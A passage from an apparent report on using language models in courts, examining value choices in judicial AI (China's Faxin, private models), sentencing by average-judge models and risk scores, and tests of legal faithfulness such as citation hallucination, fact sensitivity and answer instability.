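| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 |

The four commercial models matched the court most of the time, and in 39 of their 53 misses they were more rigid than the court. The three models with downloadable weights missed more often, mostly by being less rigid. A court that runs such a model on its own machines might therefore have the opposite problem from the one Katz and Zamir found.

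These results are encouraging about the newest models, but they don't repeat Katz and Zamir's test, because nobody told the models to choose between law and justice. The benchmark also treats the court's decision as correct, so a model would score better by agreeing with an unjust sentence than by finding a fairer outcome. Only the type of outcome and the length of the sentence determine which judgment is closest, so a model's answer could be closest to the third judgment even if its legal reasons were respectable. The commercial models missed so few cases that their lean towards rigidity is uncertain, especially for Gemini. Some may also have been trained on news reports of these cases, since the cases had all ended and their recordings were public, although the researchers changed the participants' names.

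### China's Faxin model

A court that wants its model to pursue justice has to choose whose conception of justice to use. China's Supreme People's Court has done so openly. On 15 November 2024 it presented Faxin, a language model for legal work that Xinhua's *China unveils AI model to facilitate judicial work* (2024) describes as national infrastructure. Faxin's database holds 320 million legal documents, judgments, articles and other materials, totaling 3.67 trillion Chinese characters. An official quoted in China Daily's *SPC launches AI-generated platform to help judges, public* (2024) called it a "digital assistant of judges" that can compare electronic files and extract the main points. The public can also ask it for legal advice.

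According to Sprick's *AI for China's Courts*, the People's Court Press, the supreme court's publisher, manages the model's development. A laboratory at Tsinghua University and ModelBest, a company spun out of the university, did the technical work. ModelBest's investors include Huawei, the city governments of Beijing and Shenzhen, and the state-owned liquor company Kweichow Moutai. The training data comes from four databases that the supreme court runs: almost 160 million published decisions, a smaller set of selected and edited cases, a library of laws and legal writing, and an internal service where court staff get answers about applying the law. The court thus controls what the model is trained on as well as how people use it.

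The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) apply throughout China. Sprick reports that they require everyone to follow the Socialist Core Values when developing and using judicial AI. These twelve official values include justice, equality and the rule of law, as well as patriotism and harmony. Marketing material for Faxin promises that it "steadfastly upholds a correct political orientation".

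Judges in many countries could accept most of the twelve values, but it matters who decides what those values require. The Supreme People's Court's annual work report to the legislature, *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026), commits the court to the Communist Party's "absolute leadership". Faxin's target is therefore the same one that Chinese judges officially have, and it is public. But judicial independence, as most democracies understand it, means that a judge can rule against the government. Suppose a farmer sues a county for taking his land, and the model treats protests over land as a threat to social stability. Its summary might give the county's reasons more space than the farmer's. The judge would still sign the decision herself, as the Chinese rules require, but she might not notice the imbalance.

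Sprick worries that judges in politically sensitive cases may find it comforting to share responsibility with an official system. The University of Oxford adds that training in the AI systems used in Chinese criminal justice is neither mandatory nor systematic, so many judges may be poorly prepared to resist that temptation.

It is unknown how far the required values change Faxin's answers. Sprick could not establish how the court tested the model, and it has no published results on LawBench, a Chinese benchmark for legal AI. One LawBench question he describes asks what does not belong to the "socialist rule of law". The correct answer is "openness and fairness", while "serving the bigger picture" does belong. The official formula does include the similar phrase "fairness and justice", so the question mainly tests whether a model has memorised the wording. The Socialist Core Values may make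 no difference in an ordinary dispute over a late delivery of tiles, but they are more likely to matter when the state is a party.

### Values from private developers

Models from private companies also come with values, even when nobody has officially named those values. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, asked models whether a party should break a contract when paying compensation would cost less than keeping the promise. One model recommended breaking the contract in 3.9% of cases and another in all of them. When the contract set the compensation in advance, the models recommended breaking it about 9 percentage points more often on average. Telling the models to act as an attorney made some companies' models recommend breaking the contract more often and others' less often. Rizner and Krzus conclude that a court buying legal AI is also choosing between philosophies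 of contract law.

Giving advice to a party is different from deciding a case, so a model that advises breaking contracts might still rule correctly on whether someone owes compensation. A buyer is unlikely to learn about this difference from a sales brochure. Anthropic and OpenAI publish the general principles they want their models to follow, but a court can't tell from these principles how the models will treat a tenant who keeps paying late.

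Buyers may not know which model a product is built on. When Thomson Reuters, the company behind Westlaw, launched its own model, it said it had started from an open-source model but didn't name it. According to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*, the company's technology chief later identified the base model as Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Sprick also traces Faxin to Qwen. The two products may still differ in their political values, because later training can change a great deal. But a court that wanted to check for inherited leanings would first need to know the base model.

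State and private influence threaten judges' independence in different ways. A state can use its power over judges' careers to pressure them to follow the model, and a judge who keeps rejecting the official draft may have to explain why. A software company has no such power, and a court can replace its product. But a Chinese judge knows that her model is supposed to reflect official values, while a judge using a commercial product may assume that it reflects none. The company can also change the model without asking the court.

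Democratic governments can face the first problem too. The British team piloting transcription in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber is part of the government, whose decisions people challenge there. Transcription gives the team little influence over outcomes. But if the same team wrote the instructions for drafting the chamber's decisions, the government would be helping to set the standard in its own cases.

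### One model in every courtroom

If 30 of a country's 100 tribunal judges would refuse the tenant an extension and 70 would grant it, her chances depend unfairly on which judge she gets. If all 100 follow the same model, that unfairness disappears, but then either every tenant in her position loses or every landlord does. Katz and Zamir found that models vary far less than people, which they consider generally a virtue, though one with drawbacks.

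One drawback of judges sharing a model is that they may disagree less, and disagreement helps to expose mistakes. If a shared model had given every appeals court the same broad reading of "physically restrained", the US Sentencing Commission might have seen no conflict to resolve.

It would matter less if every model leaned a different way, but they often lean together. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models and 500 people for numbers on 25 matters that the law might judge by what is reasonable. About half of the people gave a reasonable amount and the rest an ideal one. The models' answers were mostly within the range of the human ones but closer together. Asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat for repairs, most models answered 24 hours, while people tended to give longer. The models also tended to favour the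 government and companies:

| Question | People's median answer | Models' median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Detaining an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Waiting for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Barring an ex-employee from working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |

Patel and colleagues also found that the models' answers were slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. They call for more research before anyone relies on these patterns. Some of the patterns may have arisen because the models repeated a legal rule where people gave their own opinion. US immigration law, for example, gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a removal order, and many American states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice. Repeating such a rule is hardly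 a political bias, but it could still mislead a court that has to apply a standard, because a judge who asks what is reasonable for a tenant with a newborn baby needs something other than the usual number.

Uniform drafts may gradually change what people expect from courts. In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, the law professors Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman predict that AI will move courts away from "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment, and towards "codified justice", which gives priority to standard answers. AI is efficient and looks impartial, so people may come to value the kind of justice it is good at. Training could reinforce this if judges publish decisions that a model helped draft and a developer trains the next model on them, because the model's habits would then look like the courts' own practice.

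A shared model has the advantage of being easier to correct than 100 separate judges. If a court discovers that the model is too hard on tenants who were ill, a single correction can fix the problem everywhere, whereas retraining 100 people takes years and may not work. But the supplier or ministry that makes the correction could just as easily make the model harsher. The legislature would have to debate a change to the eviction statute in public, but the judges who use the model might not even know that its instructions had changed.

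## Sentencing

A judge deciding the late appeal chooses between two outcomes, but when she sentences a burglar, the statute may allow anything from a community order to several years in prison. It also gives her several purposes to pursue, which can support quite different sentences. A model that suggests a sentence therefore has more discretion than in almost any other court task.

### Four purposes and one burglar

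Lawyers commonly list four purposes of sentencing. Retribution, or desert, means giving offenders what they deserve for their crimes. Deterrence means discouraging them and others from committing similar crimes. Protecting the public can mean locking up dangerous offenders. Rehabilitation means helping offenders stop committing crimes.

Sam, an invented offender, is 20. In his third burglary, he climbed through a pensioner's window at night and stole her wedding ring. He is addicted to heroin but has spent the last two months in a treatment programme, the first he has stuck with. Break-ins in the town have doubled in a year. The statute allows any sentence up to six years.

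Judges who read the statute correctly could still give Sam different sentences, depending on what they wanted the sentence to achieve. A judge who considered only what he deserves might choose two years, because the ring meant a great deal to its owner but Sam is young and was feeding an addiction. A judge worried about the rise in break-ins might give him four years to deter others, if she thought burglars would hear about the sentence. One who wanted to protect the town might choose five because of his record. One who hoped to rehabilitate him might avoid prison altogether, because he would lose his place in treatment.

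Sam's age makes this harder. Judges tend to blame a 20-year-old less than a 40-year-old, which supports a shorter sentence if the purpose is to punish him according to his blame. But a 20-year-old is also more likely to reoffend, which supports a longer sentence if the purpose is to prevent further crimes.

Guidelines narrow the range. A guideline might set a starting point of three years for a third burglary of an occupied home, and a range of two to four years unless the case is exceptional. That would rule out the five years and probably the community order, but the judge would still have to choose between two years and four. American federal law requires judges to consider all four purposes but doesn't rank them. Some scholars propose a partial ranking, in which desert sets a maximum and the other purposes count only below it. That would cap Sam's sentence at two years, but it wouldn't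 settle whether he should go to prison.

A model asked for "the right sentence" has to weigh these purposes, even if nobody has told it how. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making*, a pilot study of 150 cases, compared the decisions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with the real parole decisions. The models agreed with the human decision-makers 56% to 68% of the time and consistently leaned towards rehabilitation. Parole is a different decision from sentencing, and the human decision-makers may have leaned too far the other way. But a parole board that used one of these models would get advice that favours rehabilitation without having asked for it.

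### The average judge

A developer who doesn't want to rank the purposes of sentencing could look at what judges do in practice and aim for the sentence they would impose on average. The average judge is then another candidate for the alignment target. This target differs from the judge using the model, who may be much stricter or more lenient than her colleagues. It also differs from the enacted law, which may allow every sentence that any of them would choose.

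The attraction, as with the shared model in section 7, is that a defendant's sentence would depend less on which judge they get. Differences between the sentences of similar offenders who commit similar offences are called sentencing disparity. Such a disparity would be hard to defend to Sam if he got five years and the judge next door would have kept him in treatment.

Models can imitate judges fairly well in some settings. In *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a pilot study using real cases, the models' sentences correlated strongly with those the courts had imposed and were about as severe. Repeated runs and different models also gave similar results. The models tested on Chinese judgments in section 6 did much worse, with sentences that differed from the courts' by more than five years on average.

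*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a study of pretrial release in which a model trained to predict judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges did. This is probably because judges put too much weight on striking details and react to noise, and a model of their usual behaviour leaves much of that out. The study is the best evidence for training models to imitate the average judge. But its researchers could measure success by estimating how much crime different release decisions would lead to, and there is no comparable way to measure whether Sam deserved two years.

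### The study of 123 retired judges

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study accepted by the journal *Justice Quarterly*, compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges. The models and judges all sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. Some of the prompts given to the models contained only the task, some added worked examples, and some asked the model to reason step by step.

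The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. Every model's sentences were also closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges' own were. The researchers suggest that properly prompted models can therefore sentence more accurately than judges.

The finding about disparity is straightforward, but it is harder to draw conclusions about accuracy from it. Suppose five judges sentence the same robber to 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. Their mean is 8 years, and their sentences differ from it by an average of 2.4 years. A model that always recommends 9 years is closer to the mean, at a distance of only 1 year. A model that always recommended 6 years, or always 10, would also be closer than the judges are on average, but being close to the mean doesn't show that a sentence is what the robber deserves.

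The researchers accept that nobody knows the correct sentence. They defend the mean as a minimal standard, and argue that a model that does better than judges even on this standard must be closer to any plausible correct answer. The table tests that argument on the five judges with four possible values for the correct sentence, assuming one exists.

| Correct sentence | Average error of the five judges | Error of a model that says 8 | Error of a model that says 9 |
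|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.4 years | 3 years | 4 years |
| 6 years | 2.8 years | 2 years | 3 years |
| 8 years | 2.4 years | 0 years | 1 year |
| 10 years | 2.8 years | 2 years | 1 year |

The defence is stronger than it first looks, because a model that matches the judges' mean sentence exactly can never be further from the correct sentence than the judges are on average. This is true of any group of judges, since sentences that are too long and too short partly cancel out in the mean. But a model that is only close to the mean can do worse than the judges. The model that gives 9 years does worse whenever the correct sentence is below 6.25 years. The defence therefore fails if judges as a group are too harsh and the model is slightly harsher.

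Even matching the judges' mean sentence exactly would achieve little if all the judges were wrong. If the robber deserved 3 years, the mean of 8 would be 5 years too long. Replacing the judges with the mean would give every such robber that excessive sentence, including those who would have received 4 years from the judge who came closest.

The mean sentence can also be one that nobody would defend. Suppose half the judges would give Sam five years to protect the public, and the other half would keep him in treatment. The mean is two and a half years in prison, which ends his treatment and protects the town only briefly. Each group's reasons support only its own sentence, so a model that proposed the mean would have to invent reasons for it.

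The study also covers only two cases, and the judges knew that nobody would go to prison. Its results depend on proper prompting as well. If the worked examples in a prompt include sentences, they give the model a rough idea of how severe the local courts are. A court with no such examples, or with a new kind of offence, might not get the same results.

### Equal treatment and individual treatment

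Reducing disparity still matters a good deal. The most lenient and the strictest of the five judges are eight years apart in their sentences for the same robber, whose guilt is the same in each case. If a model could bring the judges closer together without moving them in a worse direction, many defendants would be treated more fairly.

But a study that gives everyone the same file can't show how well a model distinguishes between files. A model that gave every robber nine years would be perfectly consistent, but it would give a getaway driver the same sentence as the man with the gun. A court could change one relevant fact in Sam's file, such as his two months of treatment, and see whether the sentence changes by a sensible amount. It should also change facts that ought not to matter, since section 6 described models that reacted to a victim's traits.

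Agreement between models is also weak support for their answers, as with Newsom's 30 definitions in section 4. Three models that all suggest nine years may just share a tendency to give that answer. Patel and colleagues attribute the tight clustering of their models' answers to a lack of variability in the models.

A Chinese case shows how treating like cases alike can go wrong. In 2016 a court sentenced Zhao Chunhua to three and a half years in prison for illegally possessing guns. She ran a stall where people shot at balloons to win prizes, and her air guns met the official definition of a firearm. An appeal court suspended the sentence after a public outcry. Her case fell into the same legal category as other cases of gun possession, but hardly anyone thought she deserved a similar sentence. A model designed to recommend the average sentence for that offence would probably have repeated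 the first court's mistake.

### Eric Loomis and the risk score

American courts faced some of these problems before language models, when they began using risk scores. These are statistical estimates of how likely an offender is to commit another crime, usually based on criminal record, age and similar facts. The best-known ruling on them is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

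Prosecutors said Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. His scores were high on all three of its scales. When the trial judge ruled out probation, he mentioned the scores along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history. The sentences came to six years in prison and five under supervision.

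Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process. He couldn't check its accuracy because the company that made COMPAS kept its formula secret. The score also described groups of people like him, when he was entitled to an individual sentence, and it took his gender into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It thought that Loomis could check the answers about his record that went into the score, and that judges who also considered other information could still sentence him as an individual. It accepted the use of gender because including gender made the predictions more accurate.

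However, the court barred judges from using a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. The court explained that COMPAS estimates the risk of reoffending and identifies needs for treatment, while a sentence also has to serve retribution and deterrence. It called the tool a "poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence. In Sam's case, a high score would be relevant to the judge who wanted five years but would not help the one who asked what he deserved.

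These limits are difficult to follow. The court also lets judges use scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison, so an offender who is denied diversion because of a high score goes to prison partly because of that score. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* quotes the law professor Christopher Slobogin, who pointed out that a high score will in practice make the minimum sentence much less likely. Loomis's judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. The court accepted this, much as Colombia's Constitutional Court accepted the Cartagena judge's account of when he had made his decision.

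### What Virginia's judges did with the scores

Courts in Virginia began using risk scores in the early 2000s. The scores for nonviolent offenders were meant to keep many low-risk ones out of jail and prison. Judges received a recommendation but could ignore it. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared similar offenders whose scores fell just above or below the cutoff for recommending an alternative punishment. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The scores influenced judges, although fewer than half of the offenders recommended for an alternative got one.

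Stevenson and Doleac found that low-risk offenders spent less time in jail and prison but high-risk offenders spent more, so total incarceration stayed about the same. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to rely on the risk scores less over time.

Part of the reason was that young offenders get high scores because they are more likely to reoffend, while judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency and often continued to do so. The scores raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. In a simulation in which judges followed every recommendation, the increase was 15 points. In the version of the study Stevenson and Doleac published in 2024, strict compliance would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences. A researcher who cares only about preventing crime would count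 much of the judges' leniency as error, but a judge who thinks a 20-year-old deserves less blame would not.

Yi-Jen Ho studied more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in the same state. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, a recommendation raised low-risk offenders' chances of staying out of jail and prison by 16% in drug cases, 11% in fraud cases and 6% in larceny cases. This is compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's finding that low scorers received shorter sentences. Ho also concludes that following the recommendations reduces reoffending. Among offenders whom the tool recommended for an alternative to incarceration, about 14% of those who got one reoffended, compared with nearly 26% of those whom judges locked up anyway. But judges may have locked up the second group because they noticed signs of danger that the score left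 out, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the judges were wrong.

The discretion that let judges make allowances for youth also let them treat white defendants more leniently. Ho found that judges refused the recommended alternative more often for Black offenders than for similar white ones, and that the white offenders' jail terms were about a month shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac found no clear change in racial disparities statewide, but disparities grew in the courts where the scores had the most influence.

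### From risk scores to language models

A risk score predicts one narrow outcome from a fixed list of facts, and researchers can later check how many of the people it rated as dangerous were arrested again. A language model can read the whole file, including the probation officer's account of Sam's treatment, and return a number of years with reasons. That makes it better suited to tailoring sentences to individuals, because no checklist could anticipate everything that matters about an offender. But researchers can't check its answer in the same way, because nothing that happens after sentencing can show that three years was correct.

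A model's suggestion is also harder to correct. A Virginia judge who received a high score for a 20-year-old knew roughly what it measured, so she could add the considerations it left out. If a language model suggests three years for Sam, that figure already combines desert, risk and perhaps the hope of rehabilitation. A judge who wants to allow for his youth can't tell whether the model already has. Automation bias, described in section 5, makes her more likely to leave the figure alone.

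As with the late appeal, a court could ask the model to set out the considerations and leave the weighing to the judge. In Sam's case, the model would set out what each purpose supports, the guideline range and the facts the answer depends on. This would do less to reduce disparity, because judges would still weigh the purposes differently, but an appeal court could at least see where they differed.

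### Sentencing tools in China

Chinese courts have used software for sentencing since 2006, when a district court in Shandong province introduced a program it had developed with a technology company. By 2023, 91% of Chinese courts were using a smart sentencing tool, according to an official report that Sprick cites. Many of these tools are openly designed to reflect what the average judge does. The University of Oxford's *China* (2025) describes software for cases such as drunk driving. The judge selects factors such as the blood alcohol level, and the program displays the average sentence in similar past cases. The judge may disregard this average.

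In Jiangsu province, the high court's system compares the judge's sentence with a predicted one and issues a warning if the gap exceeds a fixed threshold. The warning could catch a typing error or a bribe, but it could also have flagged a judge for being lenient to the woman with the balloon stall. If judges only have to give reasons after a warning, the system may improve the decision. If warnings count against them when they seek promotion, they will probably learn to stay near the average.

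The best-documented tool is Shanghai's "206" system, which recommends similar cases and suggests sentences to prosecutors and judges. Wu and Lin (2026) report in *When Algorithms Meet Justice* that the system uses more than 50 variables, from the suspect's employment history to whether the victims have forgiven him. Using data from Shanghai's prosecution service, they found that cases took 23% less time with the system. Judges accepted 75.8% of prosecutors' sentencing recommendations made with its help, compared with 65.6% of those made without it.

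The higher acceptance rate may mean that the recommendations were better, but the system also learned from past verdicts, so it would probably suggest sentences that judges are used to imposing. Prosecutors may also have used it more in simpler cases. Wu and Lin's fieldwork suggests that anchoring had an effect too. Once prosecutors had seen the system's figure, they found it very hard to depart from it, even when the facts might have justified doing so. Wu and Lin recommend that judges form an initial opinion before consulting AI.

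Defendants are in a weaker position. About 87% of Chinese criminal cases go through a procedure that offers leniency for a guilty plea, and Wu and Lin describe how a prosecutor may show the suspect a forecast of, say, three to five years and offer the lower end. A prediction of what the average judge would do can therefore help settle a sentence before any judge has looked at the case. Defence lawyers have no access to the "206" system and often don't know that anyone has used it. They can consult commercial software that analyses similar cases, but it doesn't show how "206" reached its forecast.

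Most of these tools are older than today's language models, which prosecutors have also begun to use. The state media report *DeepSeek empowers judicial administration system* (Global Times, 2025) describes prosecutors using DeepSeek's models to find laws and get ranges for sentences and fines. Guo and Yang (2025) point out in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System* that the rules have not kept up. Caixin reports that China's top judge also warned, in the March 2026 speech mentioned in section 2, that relying on algorithms could compromise judicial fairness.

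Sprick reports that models tested on LawBench, the Chinese benchmark mentioned in section 7, predicted sentences remarkably well but did much worse when they had to cite the right articles of law or apply them accurately. Such a model could suggest the usual sentence for Sam's burglary but cite the wrong provision to justify it. A judge who compared only the number of years with her own estimate would see no reason to check the provision.

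## Legal faithfulness and its measurement

A model that suggests the usual sentence for Sam's burglary but cites the wrong provision has done only part of its legal work well. Legal faithfulness is how far a model's output rests on real and applicable law, changes only in response to legally relevant facts, and states the reasons that produced it. A draft can meet one of these requirements and fail another, so a court has to test them separately. The table lists a suggested test for each and shows how a draft in the late appeal could fail it. In these examples, the statute lets the court extend time "in the interests of justice".

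| What the draft should do | Test | How a late-appeal draft could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cite authorities that exist and support its claims | Look up each one and read it | It quotes the 14-day limit correctly, then relies on an invented decision about hospital stays |
| Apply the right law | Check that each source binds this court and is still in force | It relies on a real decision that a higher court has overruled |
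| React to relevant facts and no others | Change one fact in the file and compare the drafts | It cites good law, but refuses the extension if the tenant has a foreign name |
| Give the same answer to the same question | Repeat the request, then reword it | Out of 20 well-argued drafts, 12 grant the extension and 8 refuse it |
| State the reasons that produced the answer | Add something that might sway the model and see whether the draft admits it | It refuses because a note in the file calls the tenant a nuisance, but blames the length of the delay |

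A model that dismissed every late appeal would do very well when a court repeated or reworded the request, but it would fail when the court changed a relevant fact, because it would dismiss the appeal whatever the excuse.

### Invented and misdescribed authorities

Invented cases are the easiest failure to count. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and looked up the more than 8,000 case citations in the results. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

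These rates are minimums because the researchers counted a citation as false only if the case didn't exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases. They didn't count citations to real cases that don't support the point they're cited for. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, so each document takes longer to check.

Models seem more reliable on statutes than on precedents. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) reports that 66.9% of the precedents in the models' exam answers were false, compared with 14.8% of the statutes. The models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, are old, but a similar gap is plausible in newer ones, since a country has far more decisions than statutes and most decisions attract little comment. Without any help, o3 got about 35% of its citations wrong and GPT-4o about 12%. But o3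 cited the law 681 times and GPT-4o only 103 times, so a court that looked only at the error rate might prefer a model that rarely cites law to support its claims.

Tools built for legal research search a database before they answer, which should reduce mistakes, but the Stanford study mentioned in Section 5 still found mistakes in 17% to 33% of queries. In *Hallucination‐Free* (2025), the published version of the study, Magesh and colleagues counted fabricated citations, false statements of law, and claims that a real source supported something it didn't. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) describes the mistakes too narrowly, as fabricated citations alone. The tools tested have since had successors, so the figures are a poor guide to what a court would buy today.

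Some people look instead at how often courts catch the problem. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin's database of court cases involving hallucinated material had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. In June, Liu and her co-authors had described the number of such filings as growing, but Charlotin's quarterly counts for 2026 fell from 462 to 435 to 376. He attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools, and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem.

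That may be right, but we can't calculate an error rate from his database, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without any mistake, or with a mistake that everyone missed. According to Law Gazette (2026), no reliable accuracy statistics for legal AI exist because so much of the material is confidential. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) points out that most of the cases involve people without lawyers. These people probably use different tools than a court does.

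#### Can another model check the citations?

A court could have a second model check the first one's citations. Liu and colleagues tested this by planting errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs written before ChatGPT existed, and adding some false case summaries that models had written. GPT-5, with access to legal databases and web search, found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, found fewer of the errors (62.8%), but 76.1% of its flags were correct.

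GPT-5 found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misdescribed decisions, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. The researchers say it did worse on page numbers because those of many cases appear only in paid databases. Missing cases also led the models to flag genuine citations as false. The briefs contained 132 genuine citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database of American opinions, didn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25%.

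*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* makes the general point that the hallucination rate a study reports depends on how much law its database covers. Gaps in coverage could hurt the tenant. If her lawyer cites a real tribunal decision published only by a paid service, a checker that uses a free database may flag the decision to the judge as nonexistent.

### Real cases and the wrong law

Looking up a citation can confirm that the case exists, but not that it supports the claim. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* repeats an example from the Stanford study. The research tool Lexis+ AI described a rule from the decision *Arturo D.* as good law, and cited the case that had overruled it as the source. A judge who clicked on the citation would have found a real case on the right subject.

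*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes checking whether each important claim is supported by its authority, taking into account the authority's jurisdiction, date, forum, procedural setting and legal status. A real decision on hospital stays could still be useless for the late appeal. It might come from another country, predate an amendment to the statute, or concern a court with different powers. It might deal with a deadline for submitting evidence instead of an appeal. The quoted passage might come from a dissenting judge, or only summarise an argument by the tenant's lawyer that the court went on to reject.

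Different kinds of mistake need different checks, according to Hicks, who works for Free Law Project, the charity behind CourtListener. A lookup tool finds fake cases, and a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision, finds cases that are no longer good law. Only careful reading shows whether a case supports the point it is cited for. Hicks also mentions research by the legal AI company Harvey on briefs written by AI, in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside and sometimes dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. No citation checker would catch a dropped argument, which in a judge's draft could leave the tenant's best point unanswered.

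Lawyers' duties are moving in the same direction. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. It also describes an October 2026 federal case in which someone admitted to filing propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

Models have more trouble when authorities conflict. On Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, where AI agents research realistic questions of American law, every model scored 6 to 17 percentage points lower on questions that required combining the law of several jurisdictions, courts or legal regimes. The disputed meaning of "physically restrained" in section 4 was a question of this kind, and a judge is more likely to want help with such a question than with a statute that everyone reads the same way.

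### Changing the facts

A draft must also apply the right law to the right facts. A court can test this by making changes to the file whose legal effect is undisputed. If the tenant filed on day 13, the draft should no longer say that she was late. If she filed three years late without any excuse, it should refuse an extension. The choice-of-law experiment in section 4 used this method. Moving the accident from Kansas to Nebraska changed the right answer under Wyoming's rule, and GPT-5 followed the change every time.

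The opposite test changes a fact that shouldn't matter, as JudiFair did with defendants' personal details. *LLM Safety in Judicial AI*, a paper by Xie, He and colleagues for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), did this with public opinion. They took 10,000 Chinese judgments in labour disputes, removed the judges' reasoning and decisions, and asked five models how much the employer should pay. Then they asked again, adding statistics on comments from the video platform Douyin about topics such as workers' income, including the number of comments and the share that were negative.

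| Model | Award without public opinion | Award with public opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Farui-plus | 1.85 times the court's | 3.87 times |
| ChatGLM-4-9B | 2.26 times | 2.46 times |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.82 times | 2.65 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.52 times | 1.78 times |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 1.40 times | 1.48 times |

If a court had awarded a worker 10,000 yuan, DeepSeek's average answer would have risen from about 14,000 to 14,800 yuan, and Farui-plus's from 18,500 to 38,700. Farui-plus is a model for legal work, so specialised training evidently didn't prevent this increase.

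Most of the rise in Farui-plus's overall average comes from one of the nine occupational groups, which are weighted equally. For elementary occupations, such as cleaning and labouring, the model's awards went from 1.4 times the court's to almost 17 times. Without that group, its average would have risen only from 1.9 to 2.3 times. For service and sales workers, public opinion brought the model's awards much closer to the court's.

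When the researchers added the comment statistics, they also removed some of the original instructions, which told the models to decide strictly by labour law and ignore outside factors. Part of the increase may therefore come from the missing instructions. A better comparison would have kept the instructions and added equally long statistics about something irrelevant, such as the weather. All five models are old and most are small, and their awards were quite inaccurate even without the Douyin statistics. The study does show that a model may change its answer in response to whatever it receives, which is a good argument for keeping press coverage out of the case file.

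### The same question twenty times

Language models sometimes give different answers when asked the same legal question again. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested this on 500 American federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 model summarised each case in five paragraphs, three on the facts and one for each side's best arguments, and changed the names so that other models would be less likely to recognise it. The researchers then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 who should win. They put each case to each model 20 times in identical words, with the setting for randomness at zero.

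The researchers called a model unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers differed from the rest. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, whose randomness users couldn't turn down, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions they gave it.

These percentages don't mean that half of Gemini's answers would change on a second try. A model that favours the tenant in 19 runs and the landlord in one counts as unstable, but two of its runs would disagree only about 10% of the time. With a split of 14 to six, they would disagree 42% of the time. For GPT-4o and Gemini, a disproportionate number of the unstable questions had lopsided splits, like the first example. That is still a lot of chance for a court to accept. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention a Virginia judge who settled a child custody question by tossing a coin and was removed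 from office by the state's supreme court.

A model can give stable answers that are often wrong. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times on almost 90% of the questions, yet it agreed with the court's majority only 52.9% of the time, barely better than chance. Instability also doesn't reliably show that a case is hard. The judges had disagreed in all 500 cases, but all three models gave inconsistent answers in only 24, about twice as many as one would expect if each model's instability were independent of the others'. Most of the instability seems to come from the individual model, so a judge can't assume that a case is easy because a model answers it consistently.

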